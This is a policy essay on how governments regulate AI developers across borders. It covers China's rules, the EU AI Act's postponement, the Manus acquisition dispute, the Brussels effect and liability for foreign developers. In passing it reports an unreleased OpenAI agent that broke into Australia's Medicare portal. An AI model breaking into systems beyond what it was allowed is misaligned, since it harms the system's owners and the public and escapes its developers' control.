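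Trump's claim is more accurate if narrowed to catastrophic risk, which the Chinese rules address much less than content and social control. A technical standard from February 2024 describes how to assess a model using at least 2,000 test questions. The risks it lists for those tests are mainly political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of human control over AI, but it is voluntary for companies.

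The 2023 measures also apply only to services for the public, so they would not cover a Chinese company internally testing an agent similar to the unreleased OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

The Chinese rules should therefore reassure an official in Washington who fears losing the race, because a political test delays a product just as a safety test does. They should be much less reassuring to one who fears a Chinese accident. In the model's terms, the rules raise *c* for Chinese developers but probably do little to reduce *H*, the expected harm.

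### The European Union's delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or helps the police. Providers must manage the risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the act, postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028.

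The European Commission had a practical reason for proposing the delay: the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. It also presented the Omnibus as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive. That drive followed a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, who warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology and that its own rules were partly to blame. (The Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.)

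The United States is Europe's ally as well as its rival. European officials can feel pressure to lighten their rules over investment and jobs, without fearing that the United States will use AI against them. But they kept the separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. Lautier notes that these duties already burden large models. The delay most helped companies that supply software for uses such as hiring and lending.

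### What a short lead is worth

Abiri's argument that giving up safety rules brings no lasting lead relies on Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. The American lead shrank from 9% to 2% on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. During 2024 it also fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

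The gap closed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes this to how quickly knowledge spreads. Training gets cheaper every year, many developers publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers.

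The test scores probably exaggerate the convergence. Leading models were close to the maximum score on MMLU by late 2024, which left little room for a large gap. Abiri's figures also end in February 2025 and compare released models, but developers may have better ones they have not released.

Abiri argues that rules need not slow companies down, citing the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and reformed its procedures. The example shows that licensing can be fairly quick if the agency has enough money and clear deadlines, though companies might still move faster with no review. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be a real burden, and cites the compliance costs that American banks faced after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

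The strongest reply to Abiri is that a short lead may be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose two developers each make one month's progress per month, and one is three months ahead. Once a developer reaches a certain level, it can hand so much research to its AI that it makes four months' progress per month. The leader reaches that level first and makes twelve months' progress in the three months before its rival gets there. It is still three months ahead in time, but its lead in capability has grown from three months' progress to twelve. If research keeps accelerating as the systems improve, the lead will continue to grow.

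Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. He also considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that improvements compound. He answers that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave law-abiding countries lasting advantages. But none of those technologies could help to invent its own successor, so the comparison doesn't address the reason for expecting a short lead in AI to grow.

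He is more persuasive when he argues that a leader without safeguards would soon lose control of its model, because a rival could steal and modify it. In the example, a theft would immediately erase the twelve-month lead. Even a government that cared only about winning would therefore want strict security rules for its developers.

The reply also holds only if the rules cause long delays. A two-week safety test would use up only a small part of a three-month lead, while a four-month test would put the rival ahead. If research did run four times as fast, developers would also have less time to notice a dangerous mistake. Faster research therefore raises both the benefit of winning and the harm from lax rules, and the argument for speed works only if the benefit grows more.

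### Rivalry or lobbying

Companies would want lighter rules even if they had no foreign competitors, and China gives them a good argument. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri cites, include a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025, Google told the White House that AI was a global competition and asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Trump's order nine months later was meant to do that. Google and other companies may have persuaded him, or he may already have been worried about China.

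Timing can help separate the two causes. If rivalry were responsible, rules should loosen after a rival gains ground. Sacks defended the end of Biden's order by pointing to R1, a Chinese model from DeepSeek whose release alarmed American investors. But DeepSeek released R1 the same day Trump revoked the order, so R1 can't have been the original reason. Republicans had promised the revocation in their July 2024 platform, complaining that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

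The only state law that Trump's December order singles out is Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by algorithms. The EU delayed its rules on uses such as hiring but kept those on general-purpose models. A government that feared losing at the frontier would presumably help frontier developers first, so these choices look more like responses to domestic politics and business complaints. They could still reflect rivalry if officials think the country that uses AI most widely will win, as Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on adoption might suggest.

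American states are a partial comparison, because they face many of the same lobbyists but don't conduct foreign policy. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Hochul then negotiated the fines down to $1 million and $3 million. Lobbying can evidently weaken a rule even when rivalry with China plays little part, although a governor may also worry that companies will leave for another state.

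The best evidence that rivalry affects AI policy independently of what developers want comes from September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries, but he now called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. When a reporter asked Trump the next day about slowing down or regulating AI, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). If Trump had only been doing what the leading developers wanted, he should have become more willing to slow down when they did.

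But Trump was also listening to other parts of the industry. The Financial Express reports that he spoke by phone that same month to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and would lose business in a slowdown.

The evidence on China is thinner because its officials debate policy in private. Abiri has to infer their motives from speeches and from changes between drafts. Fear of the United States could explain why they softened the 2023 measures, but so could complaints from Chinese companies or worries about a weak economy.

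## What an AI company can and cannot move to another country

A government that fears no rival state may still regulate AI developers lightly if it expects strict rules to make them leave. How seriously it should take that possibility depends on which parts of the company would move. A frontier developer can keep its legal seat, staff, data centres, model weights (the trained parameters), investors and customers in different countries.

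### The parts of a developer

An AI company can easily move its legal seat within the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic both work from San Francisco but are incorporated in Delaware, and a company can move its incorporation from Delaware to Texas with a shareholder vote and some paperwork. Texas law then governs dealings between its directors and shareholders, but California's frontier AI law still applies to it. Moving the seat abroad is harder, because American tax law generally still treats a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent.

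Staff are harder to move. A frontier developer employs thousands of people with homes, visas and children at school, and California law prevents it from barring them from joining a competitor instead. Employees who do move lose the protections of the old country's employment law, including any for reporting dangers.

A developer can hardly move a finished data centre, since a large one costs tens of billions of dollars and needs a power supply that can take years to arrange. But it can build its next one elsewhere or rent computers abroad, within the limits of American controls on chip exports. By training there, it avoids any rule that applies only to training in its original country.

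An AI company can send a model's weights abroad over a network because they are data. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can transfer in under half an hour. Officials at home can then no longer inspect or seize the copy held abroad. They can still punish an unauthorised transfer, which should deter a company whose managers and property remain in the country.

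Money moves between countries as easily as model weights, but few countries have investors who can supply as much as frontier developers need. A developer that raises money abroad may escape its home country's disclosure rules. The United States has restricted some investments in Chinese AI since January 2025. Chinese regulators now plan to stop technology firms from taking American money without approval, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (Lim, 2026). They have reportedly told the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun not to take any.

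An AI company cannot move its customers. A developer that moved everything else to Singapore would still have to obey French and EU law to keep serving users in France legally.

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that companies will find it easier to move as AI agents do more of their work, because that work can shift between data centres. Companies would then choose a country for its computing capacity, cheap electricity and light regulation. That seems plausible, but a company run mostly by AI would also depend more heavily on data centres, which are expensive to build and easy for a government to find.

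### Rules on making and rules on selling

Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $100 million a year. If the rule covers only models trained in Europe, the developer can train in another country for an extra $30 million and still sell to Europeans. Europe loses the data centre, and its citizens use a model that is no safer than before.

A market-access condition applies to whatever a company sells in a territory, wherever the company made it, so moving the training saves nothing. The developer can avoid the $100 million only by giving up its European customers. It will comply if those customers bring in $1 billion of profit a year, and leave if they bring in $60 million. The rule can therefore never cost the company more than the market is worth to it.

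The EU's AI Act makes compliance a condition of access to the EU market. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to restrict a model's access to that market.

A company can also stay and break the rule. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game with several moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either enforces its law more strictly, perhaps by extending it to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. As a last move, companies can withdraw from the market. Evasion is most likely where officials lack technical skill or need another country's help to see what a company is doing.

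Lancieri and colleagues give the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as an example of failure. The law applies to anyone who serves Europeans, but the country where a company has its main European establishment leads enforcement. Many American technology companies chose Ireland, and Lancieri and colleagues say that the companies captured the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement. That is too strong, because Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, although only after a board of the other European regulators had instructed it to impose a fine. A company's legal seat still affected enforcement, even though the law covered the whole European market. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the European Commission itself enforces the duties that apply to them.

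A market-access condition also does little about a model that nobody sells. After the Medicare breach, Australia could have threatened to punish OpenAI by excluding its other products, but it could not have denied market access to the unreleased agent, because OpenAI had never requested that access.

### Delaware and California

The classic example of a race to the bottom is American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state earns fees. According to Inference Magazine, Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from franchise taxes on companies. The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that such fees had led Delaware to write rules that favored managers over shareholders, and that other states had lowered their standards too.

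Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad rules. Managers who needed capital would therefore choose a state with good ones, and competition between states would improve the rules. The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found this premium only among small companies, and it had disappeared after 1996.

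Winter's argument wouldn't help much with AI safety even if he was right about shareholders. Shareholders can read the rules and pay less for shares if the rules protect them poorly, but a hospital attacked by an AI agent has bought nothing from the developer, so it can't respond by paying less. Lucian Bebchuk likewise argued in 1992 that competition between states over company law works badly for rules that protect outsiders.

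Delaware's position is also less secure than it was. Inference Magazine reports that since 2022 a company has needed approval from only a majority of its shareholders, not all of them, to reincorporate elsewhere, and that Tesla and SpaceX have since moved to Texas. In March 2025, as more companies considered leaving, Delaware loosened its rules on deals with controlling shareholders.

The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite tendency, which he called the California effect, in *Trading Up* (1995). American federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than other states. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep Californian buyers, and then had less reason to oppose strict limits elsewhere. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's. German carmakers that already exported to America likewise supported stricter limits in Europe, where some of their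 French and Italian competitors were less prepared.

A company can use a Delaware charter anywhere, so it chooses the charter it likes best, but only California can offer access to Californian drivers.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named a related process the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. A company adopts the EU's rule worldwide, even if other governments don't change their laws, because one product is cheaper to make than two. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which changed its chargers to USB-C everywhere after the EU required it.

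### Bradford's conditions applied to AI

Bradford lists five conditions for the effect: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, the political will to make them strict, a target that can't move away, and a product that the company can't cheaply split into local versions.

The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, so most American developers would be reluctant to leave its market. It has less influence over a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home, or over one that earns most of its money from its own government.

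Stan reports that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. To enforce the rules, the Commission also needs people who can evaluate a frontier model, and the companies it oversees pay such people far more than it does. The powers are too new to have produced much evidence about whether they work.

The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules suggests that political will has weakened. Foreign pressure may weaken it further, since Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 on countries whose digital rules discriminate against American companies. Bradford's mechanism deals with companies that might leave, but does not stop another government from retaliating on their behalf.

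AI partly meets the fourth condition, that the target of regulation can't move to another country. An AI company can't relocate European consumers, so rules about what they may buy are hard to escape. But it can train and internally test its models anywhere.

The condition about splitting the product is the most doubtful. A developer can switch off a feature for users in one country within minutes, so a European rule about features need not affect anyone else. But training a separate model for Europe might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so if the EU required a change in how companies train their models, most would probably make it once for the whole world. Testing falls between these two cases. If a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities to comply with an EU rule, the results also hold in other countries, but the developer doesn't have to act on them there.

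In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of the research group GovAI expected parts of the EU's regime to have this effect, especially where large American companies were selling high-risk systems. Lancieri and colleagues, writing after Trump's return to office, think it unlikely in the short to medium term because AI is too closely tied to geopolitics and industrial policy. Their argument is about governments, while the earlier forecast was mostly about what companies would find cheapest, so both could be right about their own part of the question.

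### Threats to leave Europe

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply and would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The final act included duties for developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code on how to meet them. Meta refused to sign but also stayed.

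At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Italy, with fewer than 60 million people, thus obtained changes from a company that had no office there.

Other companies have held products back for longer. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, while it answered questions from the Irish regulator. Apple said in June 2024 that it would withhold its new AI features because of an EU competition law, then released them on European iPhones in April 2025. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not offer its coming multimodal models (ones that handle images as well as text) in the EU. It later published the weights of such models under a licence that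 gave no rights to companies based in the EU.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is a more systematic study, covering 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers used public sources to judge why some arrived late or never. According to Figueiredo's (2026) summary, companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK. The GDPR accounted for most of the delays that regulation caused, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

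Companies released nearly nine in ten models in the EU without a delay. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and companies' public explanations may be self-serving. It also ends before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so it doesn't show how companies will respond to the AI Act once fines are possible. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the wording of the law alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 11% and 7%.

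### Arbitrage or fragmentation

A government can make evasion harder by requiring local data storage, local computers or a separately approved model, but each requirement makes its market more expensive to serve. Lancieri and colleagues think governments therefore have to trade off two risks. When countries' rules differ, loose enforcement lets companies exploit the differences, while tight enforcement splits the world market, and companies then either build a product for each part or abandon some of them.

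Without a common regulator, there are four possible results. Countries might keep different rules and accept some evasion, which works fairly well if complying costs little. They might harmonise their rules, as competition authorities partly did for mergers because one country could block a worldwide deal. One large market might set the standard for everyone. Or each country might insist on its own AI rules whatever the consequences, as China does with its controls on data and foreign models.

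They forecast "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on controlling things like computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate in groups when it benefits them. They also warn that companies could harmonise regulation themselves by persuading every government to regulate lightly. That would end regulatory arbitrage, since no country would be stricter than another, but companies would get the light regulation they had hoped to gain by moving.

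### Factories, ships and taxes

Economists have studied for decades whether polluting factories move to places with lax rules. The American Clean Air Act allows a good comparison because it imposes tougher requirements in counties whose air fails federal standards. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared factories in those counties with factories in cleaner ones, using 1.75 million plant records from 1967 to 1987. Over the first 15 years of the law, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably went to the cleaner counties, so the national loss was smaller.

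Strict pollution rules seem to push some production abroad, but they don't empty a country of its factories. Rema Hanna (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that the Clean Air Act led regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The firms did not particularly favour developing countries. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. They estimated that, for the average industry, pollution costs raised net imports by an amount equal to about 10% of the total growth in trade. Data centres, like factories, are fixed and expensive, but a developer can serve distant customers from one without paying to ship anything.

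A ship's registration is more like a company's legal seat, because an owner can register a ship in Liberia or Panama without ever sending it there. The country of registration is responsible for the ship's safety standards. Critics call these registrations flags of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, although owners elsewhere control nearly all of it.

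In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain dangerous ones until the owners repair them. Inspectors now visit risky ships more often, and they judge the risk partly by the flag's detention record. An owner who chooses a flag with a bad record therefore loses time in port. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have kept good enough records to appear on the memorandum's white list, so a registry open to foreign owners can compete for them without being lax.

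Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) examined 4,080 Swedish port inspections from 1996 to 2001. They found that the number of faults on a ship fell by 63% from one inspection to the next. Some of the worst ships may have avoided Sweden after being inspected, which would make inspections look more effective than they were.

Port inspections are a condition of market access, and they work partly because a cargo ship has to dock somewhere. Inspectors also check every ship against safety treaties that most countries have accepted. An official inspecting a foreign AI model would have no equivalent agreed standards, and the developer could keep the model on a server abroad.

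The minimum corporate tax instead removes the reward for being lax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with at least €750 million of annual revenue should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If an island taxes a subsidiary at 5%, the parent company's home country can collect the other 10%, and if it doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The subsidiary saves nothing by being there, so the island may as well charge 15% and keep the money.

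The agreement lets a corporate group exclude profits worth a certain percentage of its local payroll and physical assets, so a country can still use low taxes to attract a real factory or data centre. In January 2026, the participating countries also exempted American-owned groups from the top-up taxes that other countries collect on profits outside their own territory. Congress had considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors in 2025 and dropped it when the other G7 countries agreed to such an exemption. The tax was designed to work even if a tax haven refused to join, but the United States was powerful enough to negotiate its companies out of much of it.

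### Manus

Manus is the clearest test so far of whether an AI company can leave a country that wants to keep it. Butterfly Effect, a Beijing start-up founded in 2022, launched Manus in March 2025 as an agent that could carry out tasks such as building a website. The American venture firm Benchmark invested that April, which attracted attention in Washington. In July the company moved its headquarters to Singapore. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites reports that the company drastically cut its Chinese workforce, kept only core technical staff and ended its services in China.

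On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Lim writes that Beijing worried other promising firms would also take Chinese technology and talent to the United States. In January the Chinese government said it was reviewing whether the deal complied with its rules on exports and foreign investment. In March it summoned the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing and then did not allow them to leave China, according to the Financial Times. On 27 April the office that reviews the security of foreign investments prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to cancel it. Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law.

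Meta nevertheless unwound the Manus deal. From the beginning of June it barred Manus's staff from Meta's internal data, as The Business Times reported in *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Later that month the newspaper reported in *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) that HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were among the investors planning a $2 billion buyback. On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon be independent again and that some users would have to back up their data. It formally resumed independent operations on 1 September.

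In October Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit*. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, reported that the round valued the company at $4 billion and that both founders were free to travel again. Manus still had its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but Chinese investors now owned most of the company, and all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing.

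The company had moved its legal headquarters, core staff and customers' accounts out of China. Beijing could still summon its founders, who obeyed, and claim authority over technology they had first developed in China, and it did not need the Singaporean government to act in either case. Meta may also have had its own reasons to comply, since it sells a great deal of advertising to Chinese companies.

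Manus isn't a frontier developer, though. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Lianhe Zaobao that Manus has no large model of its own and is valuable because it makes better use of existing ones. A developer with huge data centres in China would find it even harder to leave, while one whose founders had no ties to China might ignore a summons.

Beijing has since turned the precedent into general rules. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Beijing’s power to reverse overseas tech deals unnerves foreign investors* describes regulations, in force since 1 July 2026, that let the authorities undo completed foreign transactions. Companies in sensitive industries also need approval to send technical staff abroad. The regulations seem aimed at a practice nicknamed "Singapore-washing". Semafor's *China tightens rules on outbound investment* adds that Beijing is reportedly restricting foreign travel by AI staff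 at Alibaba and DeepSeek.

In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the weights of models above certain thresholds, such as two trillion parameters for models trained on sensitive data, and would treat running such a model abroad as an export (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). They would not cover open-source technology or foreign customers' access through an API, which lets customers use a model without receiving it (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Companies have had to register exports of the controlled technologies since 16 October, even though the rules are not yet final (The National Law Review, *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls*, 2026). The events they must register include a transfer of control over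 the technology to a foreign owner (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

Rivalry between states can therefore make companies less mobile. China held on to Manus because it regards AI companies as strategic assets, and it could use the same powers over founders, staff and weights against a developer that left to avoid a safety rule. But a government that sees its developers as strategic assets may also hesitate to burden them with safety rules.

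The order against Meta was based on foreign investment law and did not depend on whether Manus's agent was dangerous. The Commerce Ministry did cite safety in its case for the October proposal, saying it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. An export licence could serve that purpose by keeping a dangerous model away from foreign criminals, but it would not require the developer to test the model before using it in China.

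## Liability when the developer is abroad

A government can bar a foreign AI developer from its market, but that doesn't compensate anyone the developer has already harmed. The victims have to sue, and a claim that would probably succeed against a local developer can fail at several points when the developer is abroad. A developer that expects such claims to fail has less reason to be careful.

### What the developer expects to pay

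Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $40 million a year is worth taking for society as a whole. But the developer will take it only if it puts the probability of having to pay for the harm above 0.4. At 0.8, the precaution saves the developer an expected $80 million a year, while at 0.05 it saves only $5 million.

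A court can take only what a company owns and, if the company is foreign, only the assets within the court's reach. With $2 billion in reachable assets, a developer expects to lose only $16 million a year even at a probability of 0.8, so it skips the precaution. It would need at least $5 billion within reach before it took the precaution. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He was writing about people too poor to pay for the harm they cause, but a rich foreign company is in much the same position if it keeps nearly all its assets at home.

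To get paid, a victim has to identify the cause of the harm, find a court with jurisdiction, establish which country's law applies, win a judgment and collect the money. The chances at each step multiply. If each step succeeds 96% of the time, the victim gets paid about 80% of the time, but if each succeeds 55% of the time, that falls to about 5%. A foreign developer can therefore ignore the threat of a lawsuit even if no single step is hopeless.

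### A claim against a foreign company

A victim who sees only some commands from a rented server will have difficulty identifying the cause. Australia learned who had broken into its Medicare portal because OpenAI reported it. American courts can order a company to hand over internal records, and a federal statute lets them do so for lawsuits in other countries, so a foreign victim might obtain an American developer's logs. But China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval.

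The victim then needs a court with jurisdiction, meaning authority to decide a case against that defendant. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a machine made in England cut off four of a New Jersey worker's fingers. The US Supreme Court held that he couldn't sue the manufacturer in New Jersey, because it had sold its machines through an independent American distributor and had not aimed its business at that state. A developer that sells subscriptions directly to people in New Jersey would find it harder to avoid the state's courts.

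Victims can also sue in the developer's home country. After the *Amoco Cadiz* spill, French claimants went to court in Chicago against the American oil company behind the Liberian-flagged tanker, and won roughly $200 million after 14 years. Indian victims of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal sued Union Carbide in the United States, but in 1986 a judge in New York sent the case to India as the more convenient place for a trial. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989.

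Determining which country's law applies is often the easiest step for a victim. EU courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so a developer can't obtain laxer rules by moving its headquarters. American courts weigh the case's connections to each jurisdiction, including where the defendant acted, and their choice of law is less predictable.

To win, the victim must prove that the developer was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the harm. American courts have not settled whether an AI system counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. If a foreign company refuses to take part, the court may rule for the victim by default, but the victim still has to find assets to collect from.

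A court can seize only property in its own country. If the developer has little property there, the victim must persuade a court in a country where the developer has assets to enforce the judgment. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires its members to enforce one another's judgments, but while the EU and Britain are members, the United States and China are not. The Convention's main provision on injuries and property damage also applies only if the act that caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. A developer that trained and ran its model at home could argue that the act took place there.

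Enforcing a foreign judgment without a treaty is possible but slow. In 1994 a helicopter made by Robinson, a Californian company, crashed into the Yangtze. Its Chinese owners sued in California, where Robinson argued that the case belonged in China. A court in Hubei province later awarded them about $6.5 million, and American courts enforced the award, rejecting Robinson's appeal in 2011. OpenAI and Anthropic are also in California, so the case is a useful precedent for someone in China harmed by an American model. A court in Wuhan enforced a Californian judgment in 2017, but that was a small private dispute over shares. A Chinese court might be less willing to enforce a multibillion-dollar award against one of the country's leading AI developers.

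### Open-weight models

A claim against the publisher of an open-weight model is weaker at almost every step. The publisher has no record of what happens on other people's computers, and whoever ran the model may have retrained it first. A publisher that only uploads files to a public website can argue, like the English manufacturer, that it didn't aim them at the victim's country. If a court hears the case anyway, the publisher will argue that the harm came from the user who removed the safeguards. The publisher may have no customers or bank accounts in the victim's country, and if it is a university group, it may have little money anywhere.

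Victims can still sue the person who used the model, if they can find him. But he may have little money, and suing him doesn't give the publisher a reason to test the next model more carefully.

### Missouri's lawsuit against China

Governments, unlike private companies, can claim sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally can't judge another state. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 sets out the rule and its exceptions.

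In April 2020 the state of Missouri sued China, its Communist Party and seven other Chinese bodies over the COVID-19 pandemic. It made four claims, including that China had let the virus spread. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* explains that a federal judge dismissed all four, and an appeals court revived only the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. Private traders can hoard goods too, so this claim fell within an exception to foreign states' immunity for commercial activity that directly affects the United States.

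Missouri could therefore sue over the trade in masks but not over China's handling of the outbreak. By the same reasoning, an American might be able to sue a foreign government over an AI service the government sold. A claim that the government licensed an unsafe model or failed to regulate one would probably not succeed, because only a state can license or regulate.

China didn't defend the case, so Judge Limbaugh's ruling in *Missouri v PRC* (7 March 2025) was a default judgment against all nine defendants. Missouri's expert put the tax revenue lost between 2020 and 2051 at $8.04 billion, and the state had also spent about $123 million extra on protective equipment. Limbaugh tripled the total to $24.49 billion, as antitrust law allows. Transnational Litigation Blog calls the damages "fanciful" and points out that the ruling doesn't discuss how much of the loss came from hoarding rather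 than other causes, such as Missouri's late stay-at-home order. The act may also forbid tripling damages against a foreign state.

Missouri appears to have collected nothing so far. A state's property has wider immunity than the state itself. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) explains that Missouri can seize a Chinese government asset in the United States only if a defendant owns it and used it to hoard masks. The Missouri Attorney General's Office has promised to pursue Chinese-owned farmland, but a private Chinese company's farm doesn't belong to any of the defendants. Treasury bonds don't qualify either, because they weren't used for the hoarding.

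China refused to serve Missouri's lawsuit on the defendants, saying that this would infringe its sovereignty, so Missouri reached six of them through diplomatic channels and emailed the other three. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* explains that an American court can't approve a method of service that violates the treaty on serving documents abroad, and Transnational Litigation Blog argues that emailing defendants in China violates it. In November 2025 Missouri asked the State Department to deliver the judgment only to the six defendants it had reached through diplomatic channels.

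That month a judge in Mississippi awarded the state more than $25 billion on similar grounds. Mississippi had dropped one of the original defendants, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, from the suit after it hired a lawyer.

In the Missouri case, the academy and the Hubei provincial government asked the court on 31 August 2026 to cancel the judgment, according to *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) in Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. Missouri replied that the request was too late.

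Meanwhile, the academy, the Wuhan city government and the Wuhan Institute of Virology have sued Missouri for defamation, seeking 356.44 billion yuan ($53.44 billion) according to Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). A Wuhan court held a hearing at the end of October. The plaintiffs will probably find it just as hard to collect, since Missouri is unlikely to own anything in China.

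But China's immunity law lets its courts give a foreign state less protection if that state gives China less. Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit* warns that if Missouri seized Chinese government bonds, China could respond by seizing American property, including property that doesn't belong to Missouri. This risk gives the US government a reason to want Missouri's effort to fail.

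In an older case that is closer to an AI attack, an American living in Maryland accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court in Washington dismissed his claim in 2017, because the exception to state immunity for injuries in the United States applies only if the whole wrong took place there, and Ethiopia had allegedly planned the attack and sent the spyware from abroad. A foreign government that ran a harmful AI agent from its own data centre would probably be immune too. Courts in other countries may be more willing to hear such claims, since an English judge allowed a similar one against Saudi Arabia to proceed in 2022.

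### Europe's new product liability law

The EU has made part of this process easier by giving victims someone within the EU to sue. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it imposes strict liability. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

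If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can claim against a company that stores and ships the product, and sometimes against a distributor or online marketplace. An importer that may have to pay for a developer's mistakes has good reason to ask for safety evidence, or a promise of reimbursement, before it sells the product. Contracts with importers can therefore give a foreign developer some of the incentive that liability would, even if no victim ever sues the developer.

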